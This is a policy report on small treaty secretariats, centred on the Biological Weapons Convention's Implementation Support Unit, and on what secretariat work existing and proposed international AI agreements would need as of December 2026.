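# Small treaty secretariats and what they could do for AI agreements

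## What a treaty secretariat is and why some have only a few staff

A treaty secretariat is the permanent staff who serve an international agreement between the meetings of its members. They prepare those meetings, collect the information that members have promised to share, answer questions from governments and, under a few agreements, inspect factories and laboratories. Some secretariats employ hundreds of people and others a handful. The best-known small one is the Implementation Support Unit (ISU) of the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The ISU has four staff for 189 member states.

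Governments that want an agreement on artificial intelligence will have to decide who will look after it. A small office is probably the easiest kind to get, though its usefulness is harder to judge. This section describes what small secretariats do now and how they came to be small.

### How states run an agreement

States that have legally bound themselves to a treaty are called states parties, and they meet at conferences to make all the important decisions about how it works. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) page *Biological Weapons Convention* lists the treaty's fifteen short articles, one of which provides for a Review Conference every five years. There the parties review how the treaty is working and decide what happens until the next Review Conference, including whether the ISU continues. Between Review Conferences, a yearly Meeting of States Parties handles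 budget, organisation and follow-up.

Both bodies decide by consensus, which means a proposal passes only if no party formally objects. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the treaty's meetings since 2006, covered the August 2026 session of its working group in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), written for CBW Events. The parties had set up the group in 2022 to find ways of strengthening the Convention, and by the end of the session delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of its draft report. But agreement on a paragraph lapses if the whole document fails, and a single delegation can hold up a phrase, as the United States did over wording on the regional and gender balance of an expert panel. The group's last session opens on 7 December 2026, with five working days to finish.

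The ISU did modest but necessary work in that session. Its staff issued new versions of the draft overnight, posted them online, worked out how much of the text had been agreed, and ran a programme that used donors' money to bring 33 experts from developing countries to Geneva. They had no say in the wording. Usually, states take decisions and a secretariat carries them out. Staff do have some influence because they write the background papers and advise the chair, but only as long as the parties find the advice useful.

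### Four kinds of work

Secretariats organize meetings, handle information, help governments and check compliance. These four tasks differ most in what a state has to concede when it allows them.

Servicing a meeting requires nothing from a state except its share of the bill. Handling information means receiving parties' reports, passing them on to the other parties, and keeping a list of national contact points, the office in each government responsible for the agreement. A state discloses only what it has chosen to write down. Helping governments includes running workshops, advising on legislation, and putting governments that lack expertise in touch with those that have it. Normally, a government asks for this help first.

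A very small staff can cover all three, at least thinly. According to its *Report of the Implementation Support Unit* (2007), the BWC Implementation Support Unit's three staff serviced two international meetings in their first year, drafted speeches for the chair, processed yearly reports from 61 states and collected contact points for 52. They also received one request for help with national implementation and began looking for governments that might help. The negotiators of the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, gave its secretariat similar duties. According to the secretariat's *Role of the Secretariat*, it distributes reports, keeps the contact points and matches requests for assistance with offers.

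Checking compliance, or verification, means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps its obligations, even when the party may not want the answer known. Someone needs the right to ask questions or enter a site. Verification also requires rules on who can order an investigation, protection for the commercial and military secrets that inspectors will come across, and enough expert staff for a finding to stand when a government disputes it. Small secretariats do none of this, and do at most the other three kinds of work.  Some do less.

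The line between handling information and checking it is unclear, though. An official who notices a blank page in a report and writes to ask about it has arguably started to check. VERTIC, a London research group on verification, included this task in a 2004 proposal for a secretariat for the Biological Weapons Convention, whose staff would analyse the yearly reports and talk to states about the gaps. When the parties created the ISU, they fought hardest over where to draw this line.

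### Why the Biological Weapons Convention has no organisation

The Convention could have had investigators from the start. In 1968 the United Kingdom conceded that strict verification of a biological weapons ban was impossible, and suggested that a body of experts under the United Nations might look into complaints instead. Its draft treaty of the following year would have let a state that believed itself under biological attack ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate. According to Zanders (2006), a specialist in chemical and biological disarmament, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a text between themselves in the spring of 1971 and dropped the verification proposals. The text kept only a duty to consult and a right to complain to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. France and Sweden were so unhappy with this that they put off joining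 for some time.

Verification was difficult partly because researchers need the same germ to make a vaccine that others would use in a weapon, so possessing it proves little unless its purpose is known. Neither superpower would accept an intrusive system, and most states were not ready to let foreign inspectors into their laboratories. Without inspectors, there seemed to be no need for an organisation to employ them. So whenever the parties wished to meet, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution asking the Secretary-General for help, and the UN set up a temporary secretariat in Geneva.

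In the 1990s the parties tried to fix the omission. Government experts examined 21 possible verification measures in 1992 and 1993 and judged 14 of them useful to varying degrees, generally more so in combination. The parties then opened talks on a protocol, a legally binding supplement to the treaty. The negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group, met 24 times between January 1995 and August 2001 and produced a text of more than 200 pages. Under it, states would have made yearly declarations about their biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories and certain production plants. Inspectors from a new organisation would have visited sites to check that the declarations were correct and complete, and would have investigated suspected breaches. The United States objected to the word "verification" itself in 1994, and by the end of the decade Western diplomats were joking about the "V-word".

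On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that his government could not support the draft BWC protocol "even with changes". *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, by Whitehair and Brugger, reports his reasons. He argued that inspections would have almost no chance of finding anything at a guilty site, and that a cheat could work at a facility it had never declared. He also said the same inspections could expose American companies' trade secrets and details of American biodefence. These complaints are compatible, because a visit to a declared site may reveal a good deal about an honest state and very little about a dishonest one. Anybody designing inspections for a technology with both civil and military uses has to answer that objection, whatever they think of the 2001 decision.

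How far the United States was to blame is disputed. An official close to the talks told Whitehair and Brugger that it was the only country at the session not to support the protocol, and most of the others saw no point in continuing without the United States. But Zanders also finds deep divisions between other groups of states, and the negotiators had still not settled how an investigation would be authorised. The American refusal ended the talks, but it is less clear that they would otherwise have succeeded. In August the delegates could not even agree on a report of their proceedings, because they disagreed about whether it should blame Washington.

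Brugger's *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* reports that in December, on the last day of the Review Conference, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate and holding yearly meetings instead. No other country supported this, and the parties suspended the conference for a year. An American official maintained that the real obstacle had been a disagreement over how to refer to states violating the treaty. When the parties reconvened in 2002, they settled for the yearly meetings.

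### Three posts in 2006

A couple of people on temporary contracts did the support work that the yearly meetings needed. Zanders observes that many diplomats thought these staff were a permanent part of the UN, although they were not on any UN organisation chart or paid from the UN budget.

As the next Review Conference approached, those who wanted something more solid knew that the United States and some other industrialised countries would resist a large bureaucracy. Most proposals therefore started with a staff of fewer than five and only then considered what those people might do. In March 2006 an official from one EU capital stunned a Geneva seminar by outlining a "small" unit of about 25, although that would have been small for an arms control organisation.

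At the conference that November and December, the parties agreed early on that there should be some kind of secretariat, but they disagreed about what it should do. Arms Control Today's *States Strengthen Biological Weapons Convention* reports that several states wanted the unit to follow up on the yearly reports that parties exchange to reduce suspicion, and that Switzerland wanted it to "check the plausibility of submitted information". Opponents led by the United States blocked both proposals. According to Pearson (2006), *The Biological Weapons Convention Sixth Review Conference*, one draft would have had the unit write to any state whose report was a month overdue. That sentence was removed, apparently because Algeria, which had never submitted a report, argued that the reports were not legally binding. An option for the unit to advise governments on their legislation was also dropped,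 along with a wider action plan that got caught up in a confrontation between Iran and the United States.

The parties ended up with an ISU that had three full-time posts, which they funded themselves, and a closed list of tasks. The unit would expire unless the parties renewed it after a review at the next Review Conference. This sunset clause was one of the United States' conditions for accepting any unit. The parties have renewed the ISU at every Review Conference since, and in 2022 they added a fourth post.

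The unit had three staff because the most reluctant governments would accept that number, and the rules let any one government refuse. Nobody had measured how much work there was. The closed list of tasks probably mattered more than the headcount, since even ten people could not have questioned a report under the same list. Many delegates were still pleased. A South African delegate told Arms Control Today that the unit was the most positive thing to come out of the conference, though a member of the same delegation thought the Convention was "still very, very ill".

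### From one ministry to an inspectorate

Some arrangements manage with less support than the ISU provides. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group of states that coordinate their controls on missile exports, has no secretariat. According to the MTCR's website, the French foreign ministry acts as its "point of contact" and distributes the working papers. Austria does more for the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement under which states declare their missile policies each year and give notice of launches. The Austrian government runs the online platform for these documents, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, and hosts the regular meetings. Subscribing states owe no assessed contributions (obligatory shares of a budget), according to a presentation by Peitl. This costs members about as little as an agreement can, but it depends on one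 government's willingness to continue.

The next group consists of small units with between three and fifteen people, such as the ISU. Another serves the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Its parties attached it to a demining centre in Geneva and, when Zanders wrote, paid for it through voluntary contributions. The Arms Trade Treaty's secretariat also belongs to this group. One paragraph of the treaty requires the secretariat to be "adequately staffed", but the next confines it to "a minimized structure".

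The largest secretariats are the inspectorates, which have hundreds of staff or more and do all four kinds of work. When the ISU opened, CIDRAP's *UN sets up bioweapons treaty support team* (2007) contrasted it with the well-established organisations for nuclear and chemical weapons agreements, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

Treaties with similar numbers of members can have secretariats of very different sizes. The biological and chemical weapons treaties both bind most of the world's states, but the biological treaty has an office of four people, while the chemical treaty has an inspectorate because its members' compliance is checked. Zanders thought in 2006 that the lack of a similar organisation had badly harmed the biological treaty, and helped to explain why it had gained only 155 parties in 31 years when the chemical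 treaty had gained 180 in nine. His argument about membership looks weaker now that the biological treaty has 189 parties and a staff of three or four. He also blamed the lack of an organisation for poor reporting and poor national legislation, which is harder to dismiss because it concerns what states do after they join.

BWPP's *WG discussions on organizational, institutional and financial arrangements* (2023) records that several speakers used the phrase "form should follow function" when the parties discussed the ISU's future in December 2023. In 2006, the number of staff had been decided first and their tasks second. States negotiating over AI may well do the same, since a small number is easy to agree on. Those designing the secretariat would then need to know which tasks a few people can do well, and under what conditions.

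## The AI agreements that exist now and who does their secretariat work

As of December 2026, none of the main international arrangements on AI has its own office like the ISU. Staff at larger organisations do the secretariat work for some, and national officials do it for others. Nobody seems to have announced who will do it for the two newest, the Paris Call and the incident channel between the United States and China. The lack of dedicated staff is easy to overlook because most of the arrangements so far require little of governments.

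### A treaty waiting for ratifications

The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only binding treaty in the group. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg and separate from the European Union. It opened the convention for signature in September 2024, and Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

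A signature signals that a government intends to join, but only ratification binds it, and very few signatories have ratified. The European Union ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), apparently the first to do so. The Dutch government's treaty database lists Albania, Armenia, Iceland, Canada and Japan among those that had signed but not ratified by mid-2026 (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*).

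The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The European Union is not a member of the Council, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Since the Union is joining on behalf of its 27 countries, the three will probably have to come from the Council's other 19 members. The treaty does not seem to have received its fifth ratification by the end of August, as it would have needed to do to be in force by now.

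Parties agree to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to assess and manage the risks that AI systems pose to all three. These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a government can either apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures", and it has to declare which. Ukraine chose the second option in May 2025, according to Overheid.nl. The treaty does not cover national defence. A state could probably comply without having any specific rule about how a company trains or tests its most powerful models.

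The secretariat work would begin on the day the treaty enters into force. The parties will meet as a Conference of the Parties, which must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months of that date. Under Article 24, each party must report to the Conference on what it has done to apply the treaty to public bodies and to companies, first within two years of joining and then periodically. The Conference decides the format of the reports. If the fifth ratification came in the middle of January 2027, the treaty would enter into force on 1 May 2027, the rules would be due by May 2028, and the first reports would be due by May 2029. The staff would therefore have up to two years to design a reporting form before many reports arrived.

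The convention gives this work to the Council of Europe's existing secretariat, which employs about 2,000 people across all its business. The negotiators therefore didn't have to agree on a new office. Parties from outside the Council, such as Canada if it ratifies, would pay a contribution that they negotiate with the Council's Committee of Ministers. The treaty has no system for giving notice of an incident. Each party sets up or picks its own body to oversee compliance at home, and nobody in Strasbourg will have the right to carry out inspections.

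### Two United Nations bodies without a budget of their own

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025, neither of which places obligations on states or covers military uses of AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Each year they summarize existing research on the opportunities and risks of AI, in a report that must be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and others discuss the subject. The resolution scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026, where the panel was to present its first report, and the second for New York in 2027.

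These bodies need more support than their lack of powers might suggest. Forty people with other jobs cannot produce a report every year unless somebody searches the literature, manages the drafts, records conflicts of interest and arranges the meetings. Some of this work requires scientific training. The Dialogue needs more familiar secretariat work, such as preparing agendas and speakers' lists, writing summaries and helping with visas.

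The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to find the staff within existing resources, at a time when the UN was cutting posts. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, a unit of the UN Secretariat, leads the work with help from agencies such as the International Telecommunication Union. Donors can add voluntary contributions. This arrangement let the Assembly avoid a dispute over funding, but supporting the panel now competes with those offices' other work. The panel also has a powerful opponent in the United States, one of two countries that voted against appointing its members in February 2026, while 117 voted in favor.

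The Assembly decides by majority, so the United States could not block the panel as it had blocked a follow-up role for the ISU. But it can decline to use the panel's findings or to fund more of them. Most of the companies that build the strongest models are American, and a panel that depends on published research will struggle to describe those models without the companies' help.

On 24 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that the Dialogue gives every country a voice and that the panel gives them all the same evidence. "We must use them to build effective cooperation," he added, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In his account, countries first get a common place to talk and a common body of evidence, and the agreements are still to come.

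### A network of national institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI models. In November 2024, ten founding members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, formed an international network of these institutes and offices that do similar work. The members have tested the same models in parallel to find out how much the results depend on the testing method, and in 2025 they extended this work to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Late that year they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain's AI Security Institute became its coordinator.

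The network was not established by a treaty, and its members are not required to give it money or reports. The British institute's role resembles Austria's in the Hague Code of Conduct on missiles. The British staff have the advantage of knowing the subject, since a diplomat could not easily judge whether two laboratories had run the same test. The weakness is that the members are government offices whose priorities change with their governments. In 2025 the British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names.

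The network would be an obvious source of technical help for an AI secretariat, but it is much less suited to being the secretariat itself. It has few members, and an institute that tests companies' models in its own country, often with confidential access, may find it awkward to act as a neutral office for states outside the network.

### The Paris Call and its missing office

On 9 November 2026 a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a political declaration that is not legally binding but contains fairly specific promises. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has the full text. The signers commit to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. They agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which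 might hold test protocols and risk assessments. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training.

A third group of commitments concerns warnings. Signers want rapid alert systems, a shared way of classifying incidents, and timely exchange of information about serious cyber incidents and cases where people lose control of an AI system. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

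Almost every item on that list is secretariat work. Someone has to write the standard format, run the repository, record how signers apply the shared classification, and propose changes when it fails. The declaration assigns none of these jobs. The signers recognise that the network of institutes can help make evaluations comparable. On incidents, they see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which leaves open whether there will be any office at all.

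The declaration had no secretariat, and the effect showed within a day, when the Canadian and Dutch governments' lists of signatories differed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch government's list of 10 November has nine governments and nine companies. Timing probably explains most of the difference, since the Canadian page described the list as still open, and Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom could have signed later. But the Japanese company Sakana AI and all four civil society groups are on the Canadian list and not on the Dutch one.

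The wording differs as well. The Dutch text and the French presidency's own version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), give the urgent priorities as transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian text omits verification. It may just be an earlier draft that someone forgot to replace. But a dispute over the same word troubled the biological weapons talks for years, and a government that later wanted to deny having endorsed verification could point to the Canadian text. A secretariat could keep one authentic text and one list of members with a fraction of one person's time.

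*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak. The criticism is fair, since the text sets no deadlines and the United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list of signers. A secretariat would not strengthen the declaration, but it could make inaction easier to see by publishing each year which signers had and had not put their evaluations in the repository. The signers would have to authorise even that, and the ISU's history suggests that some of them would resist.

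### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round due in November, and a communication channel for incidents after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that the Chinese statement was a page long and light on details. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contact as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

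The two announcements use different terms for their subject. The White House described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese State Council referred to AI in both places. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI, so the two may mean the same thing. Most researchers, however, use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, which nobody has announced. An official deciding whether to send a warning about a rogue but fairly ordinary AI agent would want to know which meaning applied.

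Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a few more details on 10 November, saying that the two sides would share testing methods and set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement identified who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not how to define it.

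Two governments can probably manage without a joint secretariat, since each can staff its own side of the channel. They would still have to agree on what counts as a serious incident, record that agreement, and keep it current as models change. If the channel works, other states may ask to join or at least to receive the warnings. There would then be work for a neutral office, though neither government has given any sign of wanting one.

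### What happened to the Global Partnership on AI

One earlier AI forum, the Global Partnership on AI, did begin with a secretariat. Canada, France and 13 other founding members launched it in June 2020 to turn expert advice on responsible AI into practical projects. A secretariat at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in Paris served its council of governments. Two "centres of expertise" in Montreal and Paris, with Canada and France as their main backers, supported its expert working groups. A third centre opened in Tokyo in 2024.

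The Partnership was split this way to give each founding sponsor a part to host and to keep the experts at some distance from diplomatic bargaining. But it meant that the people who ran the projects did not deal with the governments that were supposed to use the results. The OECD also had its own AI programme, with its own experts and many of the same member governments, and had adopted a set of AI principles a year before the Partnership existed. Officials in national capitals therefore had two sets of meetings to attend on much the same subject.

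In July 2024 the members merged the Partnership with the OECD's AI work. The combined body kept the Partnership's name and started with 44 members. Some of them, such as India, do not belong to the OECD but take part on an equal footing. The OECD's staff now serve the body alongside their other AI work, which includes collecting voluntary reports from AI companies.

We can't conclude that the divided secretariat caused the merger, because the overlap with the OECD would have been a problem for a united one too. The case does suggest that a host organisation with a programme on the same subject is likely to absorb a small body eventually. That may be good for a forum that produces reports. It would be riskier for an agreement that includes states outside the host, since their secretariat could end up answering to an organisation they never joined. The merger dealt with this by giving non-members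 of the OECD an equal place, which was possible because nobody was checking compliance.

### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

Guterres wants something more ambitious than any of these. On 23 November 2026, at the close of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, he urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another. States could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

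At the Security Council the next day, he added common methods for verifying risks and said that the companies that build AI systems must be accountable. He named aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as models. In those fields, national regulators do most of the checking on companies, and the international bodies are large.

The proposal leaves the choice of secretariat open, and its parts would need very different ones. A few people could collect and circulate incident reports. Agreeing on a testing regime would take a longer negotiation with technical advice, most of which the national institutes could provide. If independent oversight means that someone outside a government or company can examine a model and publish a judgement, it is verification, which would take far more than a small office.

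A year is also very short. The Council of Europe took about two years to write its convention, which had hardly any ratifications two years later. Guterres leaves office at the end of December (The Munich Eye, *Antonio Guterres urges AI risk framework within a year at Barbados summit*), so his successor will have to decide how hard to push. But a short deadline favours whatever is quickest to agree on, which may again be a small unit.

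The Bridgetown meeting also suggested what many governments would want from such a unit. Participants asked for stronger institutions to handle AI risks in the Global South and proposed regional pools of specialised AI chips. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. If the framework is to have wide membership, its secretariat will probably need to offer help as well as ask for reports.

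### Duties, staff and gaps in December 2026

The table's last column lists work that an arrangement's aims call for but that nobody appears to be doing yet, and powers that its members have withheld.

| Arrangement | Duties | Present staff | Missing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Binding once in force: protect human rights, manage risks, report within two years and periodically after that | Council of Europe secretariat | Report form and rules of procedure, which must wait for entry into force; incident notices; international inspection |
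| UN scientific panel | None for states; the 40 experts write a yearly report | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, with other UN agencies | Dedicated budget; access to companies' unpublished information |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | None; yearly meeting | The same UN offices | Power to take binding decisions; follow-up on what states say they will do |
| International network of AI institutes | None; voluntary joint testing | National institutes, with the British one as coordinator | Neutral office; wide membership; a duty to share results |
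| Paris Call | Political promises on evaluation, disclosure, shutdown and alerts | None announced | Authentic text and list of signers; repository; incident classification; record of who has done what |
| US-China dialogue and channel | Exchange views; warn each other of serious incidents | None announced | Named contact points; agreed definition of an incident; procedure after an alert |
| Global Partnership on AI | None binding; joint policy work and expert projects | OECD staff, with expert support centres | Incident channel between governments; any check on compliance |
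| Guterres's proposed framework | None yet; would cover safety measures, testing and oversight | None | Everything, beginning with a mandate |

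## Writing the mandate

A mandate lists the tasks that the parties have authorised a secretariat to perform. Its drafters have to decide which tasks to include, which ones the staff may begin without a request, how long the staff's authority lasts, whom they report to, and what happens when the parties cannot agree. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention settled most of this for the ISU in about a page in 2006 and have changed little of it since. They left disagreements to the ordinary rules of their meetings, which has caused much of the trouble.

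### The list of tasks

The United Nations record of the 2006 Review Conference lists eleven tasks for the ISU. Five are administrative. The staff prepare meetings and documents, help the parties communicate with one another, put them in touch with scientists and outside organisations, act as "a focal point" for information, and help the parties carry out the conference's decisions. The other six concern the parties' yearly reports, called confidence-building measures (CBMs) in the treaty's documents. The staff receive and distribute these reports, send notices about them, compile figures on who has taken part, run a secure website, handle requests and offers of help with the forms, and promote participation as the parties have agreed.

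The mandate's main verbs are "providing", "facilitating", "serving", "supporting", "receiving" and "compiling", which all describe moving information around or helping someone else to act. The staff can record that a state's report arrived, but their tasks don't include judging it or questioning the government about it, even if it contradicts the previous year's report. Nor do they include visiting laboratories or investigating accusations. A report goes on the website only with the consent of the state that wrote it, and other parties need that state's permission to pass it on.

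The parties wrote, "The Unit's mandate will be limited to the above-mentioned tasks." Later in the same document, they assigned it several more, such as producing an electronic version of the forms and tracking which non-members were close to joining. On a strict reading, the limit excludes these later tasks. They are probably still allowed under the fifth administrative task, "supporting, as appropriate" the decisions of "this Review Conference". That is the only task open to a broad reading, and it covers the decisions of just one conference, so the parties had to write it out again in 2011.

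They did so when they renewed the mandate for 2012 to 2016. According to the United Nations record of that conference, the ISU would also "establish and administer" a database of the help that states needed or could offer. States search it themselves, make their own arrangements and then tell the ISU. The staff also took on the sponsorship programme for experts from developing countries. The drafters had listed the additional tasks "rather than attempting to re-work the whole mandate", as UN Geneva (2011) reported. This avoided a second fight over the 2006 wording but kept the 2006 limits in place.

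The new work came without new staff. BWPP points out that the 2011 decision did not mention the size of the unit, which the parties fixed at three posts in the budget. The European Union's members had agreed to support a larger unit, but Spain vetoed the increase in the last two hours, according to The Trench's *BTWC 8th RevCon Final Document*, a blog post from the end of the 2016 conference. In 2022 the parties made the opposite mistake when they added a fourth post but, as CBW Events noted, did not specify what the new person would do.

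A decision to create something does little unless it also names who will build it. In 2016 the parties supported creating another database, listing the help available to a state under biological attack. Nine years later the United Nations' *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the group's chair circulated that October, still recommended that the ISU "be tasked and resourced" to create it.

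The 2016 and 2022 conferences otherwise renewed the mandate with few changes. The decision in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) uses the phrase "mutatis mutandis", meaning with whatever changes the new circumstances require. Much of what the ISU may do in December 2026 therefore depends on verbs that negotiators chose twenty years earlier to satisfy the governments that least wanted the unit.

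### Acting without a request

Two of the eleven tasks include the words "upon request", so the ISU may put parties in contact with international organisations, or with scientists and campaign groups, only if a party asks. Its clearest unprompted task is to send every national contact point a notice of the 15 April reporting deadline at least three months ahead.

That notice was acceptable in 2006, but the proposed letter to states whose reports were a month overdue was not. Staff would have sent both without being asked, but the notice goes to everybody, while the letter would have singled out the late states. So the objection seems to have been less to staff acting unprompted than to their acting against a particular government.

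A drafter can require staff to act at once without giving them anything to decide. For instance, if staff must forward each incident notice to all the parties within a day, no government can accuse them of choosing whom to embarrass. A power to warn the parties "where appropriate" would be broader on paper, but a cautious official might never use it.

The October 2025 draft hardly changes this boundary. It would have the ISU gather scientists' views on new technology, but only "within existing mandates and available resources", which is an odd condition for a new task. The staff would also compile "factual information" on the yearly reports in a form that might help states identify trends, but the states would still have to identify those trends themselves.

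### How long it lasts

The first mandate ran from 2007 to 2011. The unit has never closed under its sunset clause, but renewal requires consensus, so any one party could have closed it by refusing to renew.

The ISU nearly lost its mandate in 2016. By four in the afternoon on the last day of the conference, its survival was in doubt, according to the blog The Trench. The parties extended the mandate to 2021 but agreed on little else. They dropped the summer meetings of experts and kept the yearly Meeting of States Parties, which in the blog's view had no clear purpose except to preserve the ISU. Many delegations blamed Iran, without naming it, for using the consensus rule to defeat every compromise. The dispute was about whether to negotiate a legally binding agreement, and it put the ISU at risk because the unit's renewal was due the same week.

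The next scare was over scheduling rather than politics. The pandemic delayed meetings, and BWPP warned that the mandate would run out in 2021 if the Review Conference slipped into 2022. The conference slipped to November 2022. BWPP's *The 2020 Meeting of States Parties* (2021), a set of daily reports on a meeting held a year late, records that many delegations favoured a temporary extension and none spoke against it. The ISU was still at work when the Review Conference opened, but it took goodwill from every party to fix a simple scheduling problem.

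In 2022 the parties put their article-by-article review of the treaty in a declaration and their practical decisions in a separate part of the text. On the last day they failed to agree on the declaration but adopted the decisions, including a renewal of the mandate for 2023 to 2027. Separating the two was a sensible precaution, whether or not they meant it as one, because the renewal would have failed too if it had been a paragraph of the declaration.

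Under the October 2025 draft, the ISU would keep operating "unless decided otherwise by States Parties", though the parties would still review its mandate and performance at every Review Conference. This change would be part of a decision on stronger institutions, possibly including a new organisation. A government that wants the unit closed now only has to withhold its agreement to a renewal, but under the draft it would have to persuade all the other parties to close it.

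The reversal would make it very hard to close an office that had become useless, or to cut back one that had started to exceed its role, because a single friendly government could protect it. This hardly matters for an office with four staff, but it could matter more for AI, where a task list might be out of date within two years. One answer is to make the office permanent and have the parties revisit its tasks often.

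A sunset clause can still be worth accepting if it gets a reluctant government to agree to a start, as it did with the United States in 2006. But the risk returns at every renewal, even long after that government has had time to see that the unit is harmless. The current mandate ends in 2027, and the parties have not yet set the dates of the Review Conference that would renew it. They are due to do so at their annual meeting, which opens on 14 December 2026.

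### Two superiors

The ISU's staff work within the UN's disarmament office in Geneva. The UN recruits them under its own procedures and controls how they work. The staff also answer to the parties, who control what the unit works on, receive a written report every year, and evaluate the unit at each Review Conference.

At the close of the 2011 conference, delegates queried the estimated cost of the coming years' meetings. Richard Lennane, who headed the ISU and was serving as the conference's secretary-general, replied that his staff had applied UN budget rules and had "no leeway", according to the United Nations summary record. He said states had to find a solution, and mentioned shorter meetings or fewer staff in his own unit as examples. His answer shows how neutral a small secretariat is expected to be and how little it can do to defend itself.

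Donors cannot bypass the parties either. Since 2011 governments have been able to give the ISU extra money, but the ISU must spend it "exclusively for the mandated tasks" and list the gifts in its annual report. Without that limit on spending, a rich country could have paid for the follow-up letters that the conference had refused to authorise.

In 2022 the parties also told their yearly meeting to consider the ISU's annual report. This should have let them correct problems with the unit's work without waiting five years, but they have not yet managed to use the process.

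### How an argument about observers stopped three meetings

A Meeting of States Parties begins by adopting its agenda, its programme of work and its rules of procedure. The rules cover who may attend besides the parties. A state that has signed the treaty but not ratified it only has to give notice. A state that has done neither, or an international organisation such as the World Health Organization, can become an observer only if the meeting agrees.

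Russia has objected since 2023 to how observers might take part. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025) explains that the objection kept the parties from adopting the rules, without which they could not discuss anything of substance. The 2023 and 2024 meetings did little more than set the next year's dates.

The 2025 meeting was scheduled for three days and had 119 delegations. The chair, Clare Walsh of Australia, faced the same objection on the first morning and suspended the meeting for consultations, which were meant to last 20 minutes but took 90 and failed. About a dozen delegations then spoke, none of them explicitly in support of Russia, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). South Africa, speaking for the African parties, warned that the lack of real discussion could reduce confidence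 in the treaty. Delegations submitted their speeches in writing, and the meeting closed that evening, although the rooms and interpreters for the other two days had already been paid for.

The United Nations' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) notes that the chair drew attention to the ISU's annual report, which was item nine on the agenda, and to reports on finances and membership. Any government could read all three, but the parties have not properly discussed any of these subjects at a yearly meeting since 2022. For three years, they have had no practical opportunity to tell the ISU collectively to do something differently.

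A meeting that has not adopted any rules has no agreed basis for breaking a deadlock by vote. The rules that the parties used at the 2006 Review Conference do allow votes. A simple majority can settle procedural questions, and a two-thirds majority can decide a matter of substance once the president has exhausted every effort at consensus and waited 48 hours.

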